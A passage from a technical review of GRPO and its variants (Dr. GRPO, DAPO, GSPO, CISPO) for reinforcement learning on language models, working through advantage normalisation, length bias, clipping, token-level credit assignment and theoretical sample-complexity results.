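$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Subtracting the full group mean is therefore the same as RLOO with every advantage multiplied by a constant, 7/8 for a group of eight. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that dividing by $\sigma$ is the step that changes what the training optimises.

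| Advantage in a group of eight, two correct | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

### The full objective

If a trainer used each group for a single update, it could multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by the advantage and stop there. But generating completions is slow, so trainers often split a large batch into several updates or go through it more than once. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the completions. GRPO deals with this in the same way as PPO, and it adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The full objective, which training maximises, averages a term $L_i$ over the completions in each group:

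$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right]$$

$$L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

The symbols not yet defined are these:

- $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in completion $y_i$.
- $\rho_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\, /\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ is the probability ratio: how likely the token is now, divided by how likely it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that wrote the group.
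- The clip function returns $\rho_{i,t}$ if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.
- $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at one token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty.

At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient of $\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i$ is $\hat{A}_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$, the REINFORCE term. Clipping matters only in later updates. Once a token from a correct answer has become more than 20% likelier than it was at sampling, the minimum selects the clipped expression, which is constant, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens to a token from a wrong answer once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The minimum keeps the gradient if a token from a correct answer has become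 less likely or a token from a wrong answer has become more likely. For example, a token from a wrong answer that has become 50% likelier still gets the full gradient pushing its probability down.

The penalty uses the estimate

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid \cdot)}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid \cdot)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid \cdot)}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid \cdot)} - 1$$

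where the dot stands for the prefix. Its advantage over a plain log-ratio is that it's never negative. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The log-ratio of policy to reference is +0.69 for one token and −0.41 for the other, while $D$ is 0.19 and 0.09. Both estimates average to the true divergence of 0.14, but the values of $D$ vary much less.

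DeepSeek tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked mathematics solutions. The training used about 144,000 questions, 64 answers per question, a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer and $\beta$ = 0.04, and a reward model scored the answers. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek made only one update per round of sampling, so the ratios stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect.

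### Averaging over the tokens of an answer

The factor $1/|y_i|$ makes training discourage each token of a wrong answer less strongly as the answer gets longer. In the group of eight, each token of a 500-token wrong answer has a weight of −0.58/500, or about −0.00115. In an equally wrong answer of 5,000 tokens, each token has a weight of about −0.000115, a tenth as much. Among correct answers, the factor favours short ones, because it gives each of their tokens a larger positive weight.

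*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a length bias in dividing by completion length. The unbiased gradient sums over all tokens at full weight, so a longer answer's extra tokens don't make up for the smaller weight on each token. Dividing by length amounts to training on $\hat{A}_i / |y_i|$ instead of $\hat{A}_i$, and a wrong answer can improve that value just by getting longer.

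The bias also appears in implementations of PPO. PPO's original objective does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of fixed length, so dividing by that length only rescales the loss.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

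The standard deviation affects the balance between prompts. To see how, leave out length averaging, clipping and the KL penalty, and let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average of these directions over the correct answers and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. If a share $\mu$ of the group is correct, then correct answers have an advantage of $(1-\mu)/\sigma$ and wrong ones $-\mu/\sigma$, so

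$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i s_i = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The last step uses $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$. Each update moves the policy away from its average wrong answer and towards its average correct one, with a strength equal to the standard deviation $\sigma$. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the strength would be $\sigma^2$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO advantage, correct | GRPO advantage, wrong | Strength with division ($\sigma$) | Strength without ($\sigma^2$) |
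|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Evenly split groups produce the strongest updates with or without division by $\sigma$, but the division makes the difference between groups smaller. A group with one correct answer produces an update 66% as strong as an evenly split group's with the division, and 44% as strong without it. If all the scores are the same, $\sigma$ is zero and there is no update.

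For large groups, this reweighting changes the objective. Let $p$ be the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Without the division, the expected update is the gradient of $p$. The division scales this gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which makes it the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. An improvement from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, then counts almost twice as much as one from 50% to 55%.

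Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update strength without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The shift was smaller because small groups on very easy or very hard problems often have identical scores.

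Liu and colleagues call the reweighting a difficulty bias. Whether it is harmful depends on the purpose of the training, since extra weight on hard problems may be welcome. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so, unlike in a language model, progress on one could not help or hurt another. Removing the division also makes every update at most half as strong, so at the same learning rate some of the gap would come from slower training.

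Dividing by the group's standard deviation is more clearly useful with reward models, because it puts groups on the same scale when scores vary widely on one prompt and barely on another. But it also magnifies tiny differences. If four essays score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed a test and four had passed. When the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01, most of that update is noise.

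Larger groups give a better estimate of the contrast between correct and wrong answers, but they may not add many new directions to the gradient. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight answers. They measured the effective rank of the answers' separate contributions to the gradient, which is roughly the number of distinct directions among them, and found it was about two for every group size. This is informative only for groups of four and eight, since a group of two can't have an effective rank above two. The model still learned faster with the larger groups.

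### Revisions to the update

Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes both divisions. The advantage becomes $R_i - \mu$, and a constant such as the maximum permitted length replaces $|y_i|$. Apart from scale, the result is RLOO with PPO's clipping. When Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, Dr. GRPO maintained benchmark accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter. The comparison removed both divisions together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Shen and colleagues note that the gradient also becomes noisier. A 5,000-token answer now contributes ten times as many equally weighted terms as a 500-token one, so a few long answers can dominate an update.

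DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) keeps the standard deviation but changes the clipping and the averaging. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) gives an objective that divides the sum over all tokens in a group by the group's total token count, $\sum_i |y_i|$. Tokens in the same group then have equal weight apart from their answer's advantage, so a long wrong answer no longer receives a smaller penalty per token because of its length. A smaller dependence on length remains between groups, because a group with four times as many tokens gives each of them a quarter of the weight.

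DAPO's Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. The usual upper limit of 1.2 restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20% more likely anyway, whereas one with a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012. If that token's probability rose to the limit in each of ten rounds of sampling, it would reach about 0.06, compared with about 0.12 under an upper limit of 1.28. Unlikely tokens often start a different approach to a problem, so holding them back makes the policy's answers increasingly similar.

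*DAPO* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, averaging accuracy over 32 attempts. Accuracy was 38% with Clip-Higher, 42% after adding a penalty for overlong answers and switching to token-level averaging, and 50% after adding dynamic sampling, which replaces groups with identical scores. Token-level averaging therefore accounts for only part of the four-point gain from 38% to 42%. *DAPO* describes its effect on accuracy as small and says its main benefit is stability. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that the averaging improves stability by keeping the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its token choices are, from rising too far.

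Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, changes the probability ratio. GRPO rewards a whole answer but computes and clips a ratio for each token. Shen and colleagues describe this as a mismatch, because a score for the whole sequence calls for a correction at the level of the sequence. GSPO uses one ratio for the answer:

$$\rho_i^{\text{seq}} = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

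GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so small differences don't compound as they do in the plain ratio for a whole completion. But with the exponent, the ratio no longer makes the gradient estimate unbiased, so the argument from the policy gradient theorem supports using the whole completion as the unit more than it supports this formula.

The geometric mean has two further consequences. If one token in 1,000 doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, the ratio is just 1.0007, so GSPO needs clipping limits within a few ten-thousandths of 1. When an answer crosses a limit, all of its tokens drop out together. The Qwen team reported that GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently, which suggests that many of GRPO's token-level gradients were of little use. The exponent also brings back the length bias. The gradient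 of $\rho_i^{\text{seq}}$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho_i^{\text{seq}} = \rho_i^{\text{seq}}\, \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

and a 5,000-token wrong answer again has a tenth of the penalty per token.

CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, takes the opposite approach to clipping and lets no token drop out. It caps the ratio, treats the capped value as a fixed weight, and multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by it:

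$$\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\; \hat{A}_i\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

If a token from a correct answer in the group of eight has become 1.5 times as likely since sampling, its full weight would be 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60. With a limit of 1.2 on this probability ratio, GRPO gives the token a weight of zero and CISPO gives it 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. MiniMax was concerned about words such as "wait" and "however", which are unlikely but can redirect a line of reasoning. Their ratios tend to pass the limit after the first update on a batch, and GRPO then leaves them out of the remaining updates. In MiniMax's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps.

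| Method | Divides by standard deviation | Averages the token terms over | Probability ratio | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Each answer | Per token | Token loses its gradient |
| Dr. GRPO | No | A constant | Per token | Token loses its gradient |
| DAPO | Yes | The whole group | Per token, higher upper limit | Token loses its gradient |
| GSPO | Yes | Each answer, through the exponent | Per answer | Answer loses its gradient |
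| CISPO | Yes | The whole group | Per token | Token keeps its gradient, with a capped weight |

### Why do answers grow longer during training?

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on supervised examples, and the model's answers kept getting longer during training. Many researchers saw this as a sign that the model was learning to reason, since the longer answers included more checking and reconsidering. Critics of GRPO attribute at least some of the growth to the update rule.

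The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers grew longer while the reward was rising. Once the reward levelled off, answers kept lengthening under GRPO but did so less under Dr. GRPO. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. Some of the growth therefore accompanies real improvement, and some appears to come from the normalisation. Averaging over each answer's tokens is a likelier cause of this extra growth than dividing by the standard deviation, which has no direct connection with length.

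They also found reasons to doubt that reflection explains the improvement. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote more of them, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

Answers also grew longer in two projects that reproduced the R1-Zero pattern with PPO. Both projects' code divides by answer length, as GRPO does, so this growth does not rule out that division as a cause.

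In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni and colleagues make the stronger claim that uniform credit is the primary driver of longer answers. Their evidence is how the length of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's answers changed during the Countdown training. With GRPO, correct answers grew slightly, while wrong ones shortened at first and then became much longer. Training on correct and wrong answers with equal weights had the same effect. When they trained on correct answers alone, lengths hardly changed.

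These results show that the growth depends on training on wrong answers, as expected from the length bias. They don't show that uniform credit causes the growth, because all the methods compared use uniform credit. Dr. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, yet its wrong answers are much shorter than GRPO's. Uniform credit has the same expected gradient as perfect token-by-token credit, so on average it can't favour long answers. Samineni and colleagues do mention scaling by length as part of the mechanism, and that scaling is enough to explain the bias without uniform credit.

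Their curves may also partly reflect a change in which problems the model got wrong. As training progressed, the model gave fewer wrong answers, and the problems it still got wrong were presumably harder. If harder problems lead to longer attempts, the average length of wrong answers would rise even if the model's answer to each problem stayed the same length. Comparing lengths on a fixed set of problems would remove this effect.

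The length bias is also limited in a way that explains why the growth is concentrated in wrong answers. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if correctness had nothing to do with length, the pull towards shorter correct answers and the pull towards longer wrong ones would cancel on average. The averaging can change overall length only if long answers fail more or less often than short ones, or if the policy can detect when an attempt is going badly. If long answers fail more often, an unbiased update would shorten them, and the averaging weakens that correction.

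The bias seems to affect accuracy less. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and found the same pattern of performance with and without Liu and colleagues' correction. GRPO and Dr. GRPO also have similar benchmark scores. Together, these results suggest that the main harm of the bias is unnecessary text.

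### Which parts have lasted?

By mid-2026, GRPO's central idea of replacing the critic with a group of sampled answers was standard practice. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 review, finds that policy gradient methods without a critic dominate, and that nearly all methods use the final score rather than a learned prediction of it.

The KL penalty has become less common in training on verifiable answers, and both DAPO and Dr. GRPO omit it. Averaging within each answer has also become less common. Dr. GRPO, DAPO and CISPO all drop it, although GSPO keeps a version of it in its exponent.

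Researchers agree less about the standard deviation and the probability ratio. DAPO, GSPO and CISPO still divide by the standard deviation, despite the argument against it, and each handles the ratio differently. Published comparisons mostly test one complete recipe against another. Shen and colleagues, who review several dozen variants, point out that nobody has systematically studied how the fixes interact, so two changes that each help on their own may not help together.

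## What does it cost to give every token the same credit?

GRPO and its revisions all compute one advantage per completion, so a token that determines the outcome gets the same weight as a filler token. Apart from the effects of normalisation, the gradient estimate still averages to the true policy gradient over many rollouts. But the estimate is noisy because each rollout pushes the probabilities of all its tokens up or down, and the pushes unrelated to the score take many rollouts to cancel out.

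Mishra and colleagues argue that giving every token the same credit also biases the estimates of later tokens' advantages, at least in tasks with several turns. GRPO subtracts the same estimate of the prompt's value at every position, but a later token should be compared with the value of its own prefix. The average weight on that token therefore differs from its true advantage by the change in prefix value since the prompt, plus any reward already earned. The gradient stays unbiased because this difference is fixed for a given prefix and acts as another baseline.

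### One deciding choice among many

Suppose a completion consists of $T$ choices between A and B. The policy makes each choice independently, with probability 1/2 for either option, and the reward is 1 if the first choice is A and 0 otherwise. Each choice has its own logit, and raising that logit makes A more likely. The gradient of a choice's log-probability with respect to its logit is +1/2 if the policy picked A and −1/2 if it picked B. With a baseline of 1/2, the completion's advantage is +1/2 if it began with A and −1/2 if it began with B.

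For the first choice, the two signs always agree. A rollout that begins with A contributes (+1/2) × (+1/2) = 1/4 to the first logit, and one that begins with B contributes (−1/2) × (−1/2) = 1/4. Success and failure are equally informative. For every other choice, the sign of the advantage has nothing to do with what the policy picked, so the contribution is +1/4 or −1/4 at random. The squared length of the expected gradient and the total variance of the estimate from one rollout are

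$$\left\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\right\|^2 = \frac{1}{16}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{T-1}{16}$$

Averaging over $N$ rollouts divides the variance by $N$, so the squared signal equals the remaining variance when $N = T - 1$. For a completion with $T = 1{,}000$ choices, that takes 999 rollouts.

Exact prefix values would remove the noise. The prefix value starts at 1/2, becomes 1 or 0 after the first choice, and then stays fixed. Every later choice therefore has zero advantage, and a single rollout gives the true gradient.

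| Weight on each choice | Squared signal | Squared noise, one rollout | Rollouts for signal to match noise, $T$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no baseline | 1/16 | 1/16 + ($T$ − 1)/8 | 1,999 |
| Score minus 1/2 | 1/16 | ($T$ − 1)/16 | 999 |
| Exact advantage of the choice | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |

In this example the noise does no harm, because it falls on logits that don't affect the reward. But a neural network computes all its logits from the same parameters, so the irrelevant updates and the useful one change the same weights. In the extreme case, a single logit controls all 1,000 choices. Its true gradient is still 0.25, but the estimate from one rollout has a standard deviation of 7.9 and has the wrong sign about 47% of the time. With 999 rollouts, that falls to about 16%.

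The noise-to-signal ratio is the same when credit is spread evenly across the choices as when one choice has all of it. Suppose the score is the share of choices that are A, so every choice matters equally. Each logit then has a true gradient of $1/(4T)$, the squared signal is $1/(16T)$ and the squared noise is $(T-1)/(16T)$, so the ratio is again $T - 1$. The estimate is noisy because a single score combines the effects of many choices.

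### How real completions differ

Gradient noise also grows with answer length in a real model. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far each answer's gradient was from the average. In the part of the last layer they plotted, the squared distance rose in proportion to the answer's length.

Their remedy is to give long answers less weight. The strongest version makes the weight inversely proportional to length, which gives the answers in a group the same relative weights as GRPO's averaging. They call the method unbiased, but the proof assumes that answers of every length have the same expected gradient. If long answers fail more often, that assumption is false and the length bias within each group remains. Even so, on Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model, the new weights cut the number of steps DAPO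 needed to reach 86.6% accuracy from 1,000 to 375.

Most tokens in a real completion are far from even choices, so they add less noise to the gradient. When the policy gives its favoured token a probability of 0.99, the average squared gradient on the logit is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. If 50 of the 1,000 choices in the example were even, the other 950 had a 0.99 favourite, and one of the even choices decided the reward, the number of rollouts needed would fall from 999 to about 87.

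Real tokens also rarely decide everything. There is an exact limit on how much they can matter in total, provided that the verifier always gives the same completion the same score. Writing a token moves the prefix value from $V(s_t)$ to $Q(s_t, y_t)$. These moves average to zero at each prefix, and together they lead from the prompt's value to the final score, so their variances add up to the variance of the score:

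$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)\right)^2\right] = \text{Var}(R)$$

For a problem with a 50% pass rate, the total is 0.25, and the first choice in the example accounts for all of it. If each consequential token moved the prefix value by 0.1, it would contribute 0.1², or 0.01, to the total, so completions could contain at most 25 such tokens on average.

*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single token changes the chance of success. It used 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. For each problem, it chose a position where the model was especially uncertain about the next token, forced each token that the model gave a probability of at least 1%, and sampled 128 continuations from each. The success rates of the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average,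 and by more than 14.1 points in one case in ten. If a model chose evenly between two tokens 7.3 points apart, it would take almost 190 such choices to account for the variance in outcome on a problem it solves half the time.

The true gaps are probably smaller than the measured ones. With 128 continuations, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so five tokens with the same true rate would show a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest estimates by chance. Estimates near 0 or 100% are more precise, so chance may not explain the whole average gap. A simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activations also ranked the tokens better than chance on problems that Yang and colleagues had not used to fit it, so some of the differences are real.

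In practice, the first token has very little effect on accuracy, unlike in the example, where it determines the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 20 most likely first tokens, and accuracy changed by a few points at most. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the most likely first token was 14 million times as probable as the twentieth, but accuracy differed by only 2.2 points between the two.

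### Which sentences decide an answer?

The small effects of single tokens can add up to a large effect for a whole sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured sentence effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten competition problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

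For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second set, they kept only those where the new sentence had a different meaning. They measured the original sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on average and made up about 30% of all sentences. Calculations and recalled facts made up more than half and had less influence.

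An essential calculation can score low on this measure because the model would have carried it out anyway. This is right for credit assignment, since a token's advantage compares it with what the policy would otherwise have written. A necessary step that the policy never omits therefore has an advantage of zero. Unlike advantage, however, the measure also counts a sentence as important when it shifts the model from one wrong answer to another, even though the reward stays at 0.

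In one of the solutions, the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially works toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The chance of a correct final answer declines steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and that chance jumps. The solution ends with the correct answer, so uniform credit would reinforce sentences 6 to 12 as strongly as sentence 13.

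A model can become likely to reach an answer well before the answer appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) cut reasoning off at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer if the model had to reply immediately. That probability jumped sharply when the model arrived at the answer. Bogdan and colleagues also tried forcing an immediate reply, but in the binary-digits problem this test did not detect the importance of sentence 13, because the model had chosen a method there but not yet used it. A training method that placed credit at the jump in immediate answers would therefore reward the end of the calculation but not the decision to start it.

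These twenty solutions, all from one model, show that adjacent sentences can have opposite effects on the outcome even though every token in the completion gets the same weight. They are not enough to establish how concentrated credit usually is.

### Why training works anyway

In the example with $T$ choices, about half of the successful rollouts pick A at the seventh choice and half pick B, and the same is true of the failures. The pushes on that choice therefore mostly cancel, while the pushes on the first choice add up. Over 1,000 rollouts from the same policy, the first logit receives a total push of 250, and each of the others receives a push in a random direction with a typical size of about 8.

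*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) looks for this effect in language models. It compares the expected reward after a token, $Q$, with the expected reward when the policy picks something else at the same prefix, $Q_{\text{other}}$. If the token has probability $\pi$, the prefix value is the mixture $V = \pi Q + (1 - \pi) Q_{\text{other}}$, which gives

$$Q - Q_{\text{other}} = \frac{Q - V}{1 - \pi}$$

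so this token value is the ordinary advantage on a different scale. The experiment estimated it by sampling continuations, then applied repeated GRPO updates to one fixed batch. Tokens that became more likely had higher values than tokens that became less likely, and the gap widened with each update. Uniform weights had therefore produced a net update that distinguished better tokens from worse ones.

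In a small group, the credit given to irrelevant choices doesn't fully cancel. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and every answer involves the same 500 irrelevant choices, each between two equally likely options. About four of those choices will match correctness perfectly by chance, with one option in both correct answers and the other in all six wrong ones. Training reinforces these accidental patterns until other groups counteract them.

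Completions that begin identically allow a more direct comparison, because their shared opening receives credit according to the average score of the answers that used it. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a problem. Four begin with the same tokens defining a variable, and three of those are correct. The other four begin with the same tokens trying small cases, and one of those is correct. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The tokens of the first opening follow the same prefix in all four answers, so their gradients are identical and their weights add up to +2, or +0.5 per answer. The second opening gets −0.5 per answer.

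A process reward model scores the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that GRPO's objective equals one in which every shared stretch of text has its own reward, the mean score of the completions that contain it. The proof assumes token-level averaging, as in DAPO, and one update per batch.

To find out how often completions overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six completions. In 99.8% of 6,700 groups, some completions shared a longer opening than the whole group did. This condition is easy to meet, since two completions need to share only one token more than the whole group does. The proportion of each completion that lies in shared openings is more informative, and it rose sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off and its completions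 became more alike.

The theorem describes the ordinary GRPO update in different terms, so it doesn't reduce the noise calculated above. Completions in the $T$-choice example also share openings, but in a group of eight, each typically shares only about its first three choices with the completion it matches for longest. Every later token carries the score of its own completion alone.

Sullivan and Koller also describe what they consider a flaw. A shared opening gets one push per copy, so when most of its continuations fail, training makes that opening less likely, even if the best completion starts with it. They tested this with GPT-2-small, which chose left or right four times. In one version, a single path scored 1, the seven other paths with the same first move scored −1, and the remaining eight scored 0.7. Models trained with GRPO took the best path early in training but never in the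 last 50 steps. Over those same steps, models trained with λ-GRPO, a variant that divides each push by the number of copies, took it 75% of the time.

Finer credit would not have solved this problem. When the policy moves at random, the first move towards the best path leads to an average score of (1 − 7)/8 = −0.75 and the other move leads to 0.7, so exact prefix values would also favour the other move. The move towards the best path is better only once the policy reliably makes the right moves after it, and training steers the policy away from that path before it has learned them. λ-GRPO succeeds by departing from the true gradient. In mathematics training with a KL penalty, it raised the average over five benchmarks from 53.9% to 57.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and left a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at about 10%.

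Rollouts from a real model may also be less independent than the example implies. If eight rollouts push at random on 1,000 separate logits, their contributions to the gradient point in nearly unrelated directions and have an effective rank close to eight. Mishra and colleagues measured an effective rank of only about two. They attribute this to uniform credit combined with advantages that sum to zero. By their count, however, the zero sum lowers the maximum rank for a group of eight only to seven. The rest of their explanation, that answers to the same prompt resemble one another, is a hypothesis.

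The study doesn't compare uniform credit with token-level credit, so it can't show that uniform credit causes the low rank. The measure may also reflect a harmless effect. If all eight answers share a component, their separate contributions look alike, but that component cancels out of the update because the advantages sum to zero. The measurements also cover only selected layers of one small model, with three random seeds.

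### How much could a better learner extract?

The $T$-choice example describes the noise in one kind of update. A different algorithm might learn more from the same scores, and several theoretical papers analyze how many rollouts even the best algorithm would need. Their results range from moderately more rollouts to exponentially more.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of $n$ recorded rollouts with $H$ steps each. They assume that each rollout's score is the sum of hidden step rewards, and that each step reward depends only on the current state and action. Their method uses half of the rollouts to find the step rewards whose sums best fit the scores. It then labels every step in the other half with these estimates and passes the result to any algorithm that requires step rewards. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the additional error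 is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For a fixed error, the number of rollouts grows with the cube of $H$, so the penalty is polynomial.

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the data-collecting policy did. Suppose the data-collecting policy chose A or B with equal probability at each of $H$ steps, and the new policy always picks A. If the state records only the step number, $C$ is 2, while the probability of the whole sequence of As rises by a factor of $2^H$. As their main technical result, Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller number is enough.

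Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when the learner sees only the sum of step rewards, each between 0 and 1, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts under good coverage, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. When the learner sees every step reward, the lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The total score can be as large as $H$, so a reasonable target is $\varepsilon = H/10$, which turns the two expressions into $100H^2$ and $100H$. Seeing only the total adds a factor of $H$, much as uniform credit added a factor of about $T$ in the example. The problems used to prove their lower bound also resemble that example, with a fixed chain of steps, two actions at each step, and a coverage coefficient of at most 2.

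The result changes if the score is 1 only when every step succeeds. The problem is then like guessing the combination of a lock with $H$ binary digits. Feedback on every digit would reveal the combination after one attempt, but here a wrong combination scores 0 however many digits are wrong, so almost every rollout gets the same score. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm needs on the order of $2^H$ rollouts. For $H = 20$, it needs at least 262,144 before the expected shortfall can drop below 1/8.

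Very short tasks can also require exponentially many rollouts. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that collect their own data. They construct two-step problems in which the step rewards have $d$ unknown parameters. A learner that sees both rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts, but one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in $d$. With only the sum, the task becomes as hard as learning a function that is flat up to a threshold and rises only beyond it. Almost all actions can fall on the flat part, where the score doesn't indicate which changes would bring the learner closer to the threshold.

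| Work | Score | Rollouts needed with the score alone | Rollouts needed with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | Polynomial in $H$, if coverage is good | Fewer by at most a polynomial factor |
| Ren and Xie | Sum of step rewards | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | At least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ren and Xie | 1 only if every step succeeds | At least of order $2^H$ | One, in the lock example |
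| Chen and colleagues | Sum of two step rewards with $d$ parameters | Exponential in $d$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

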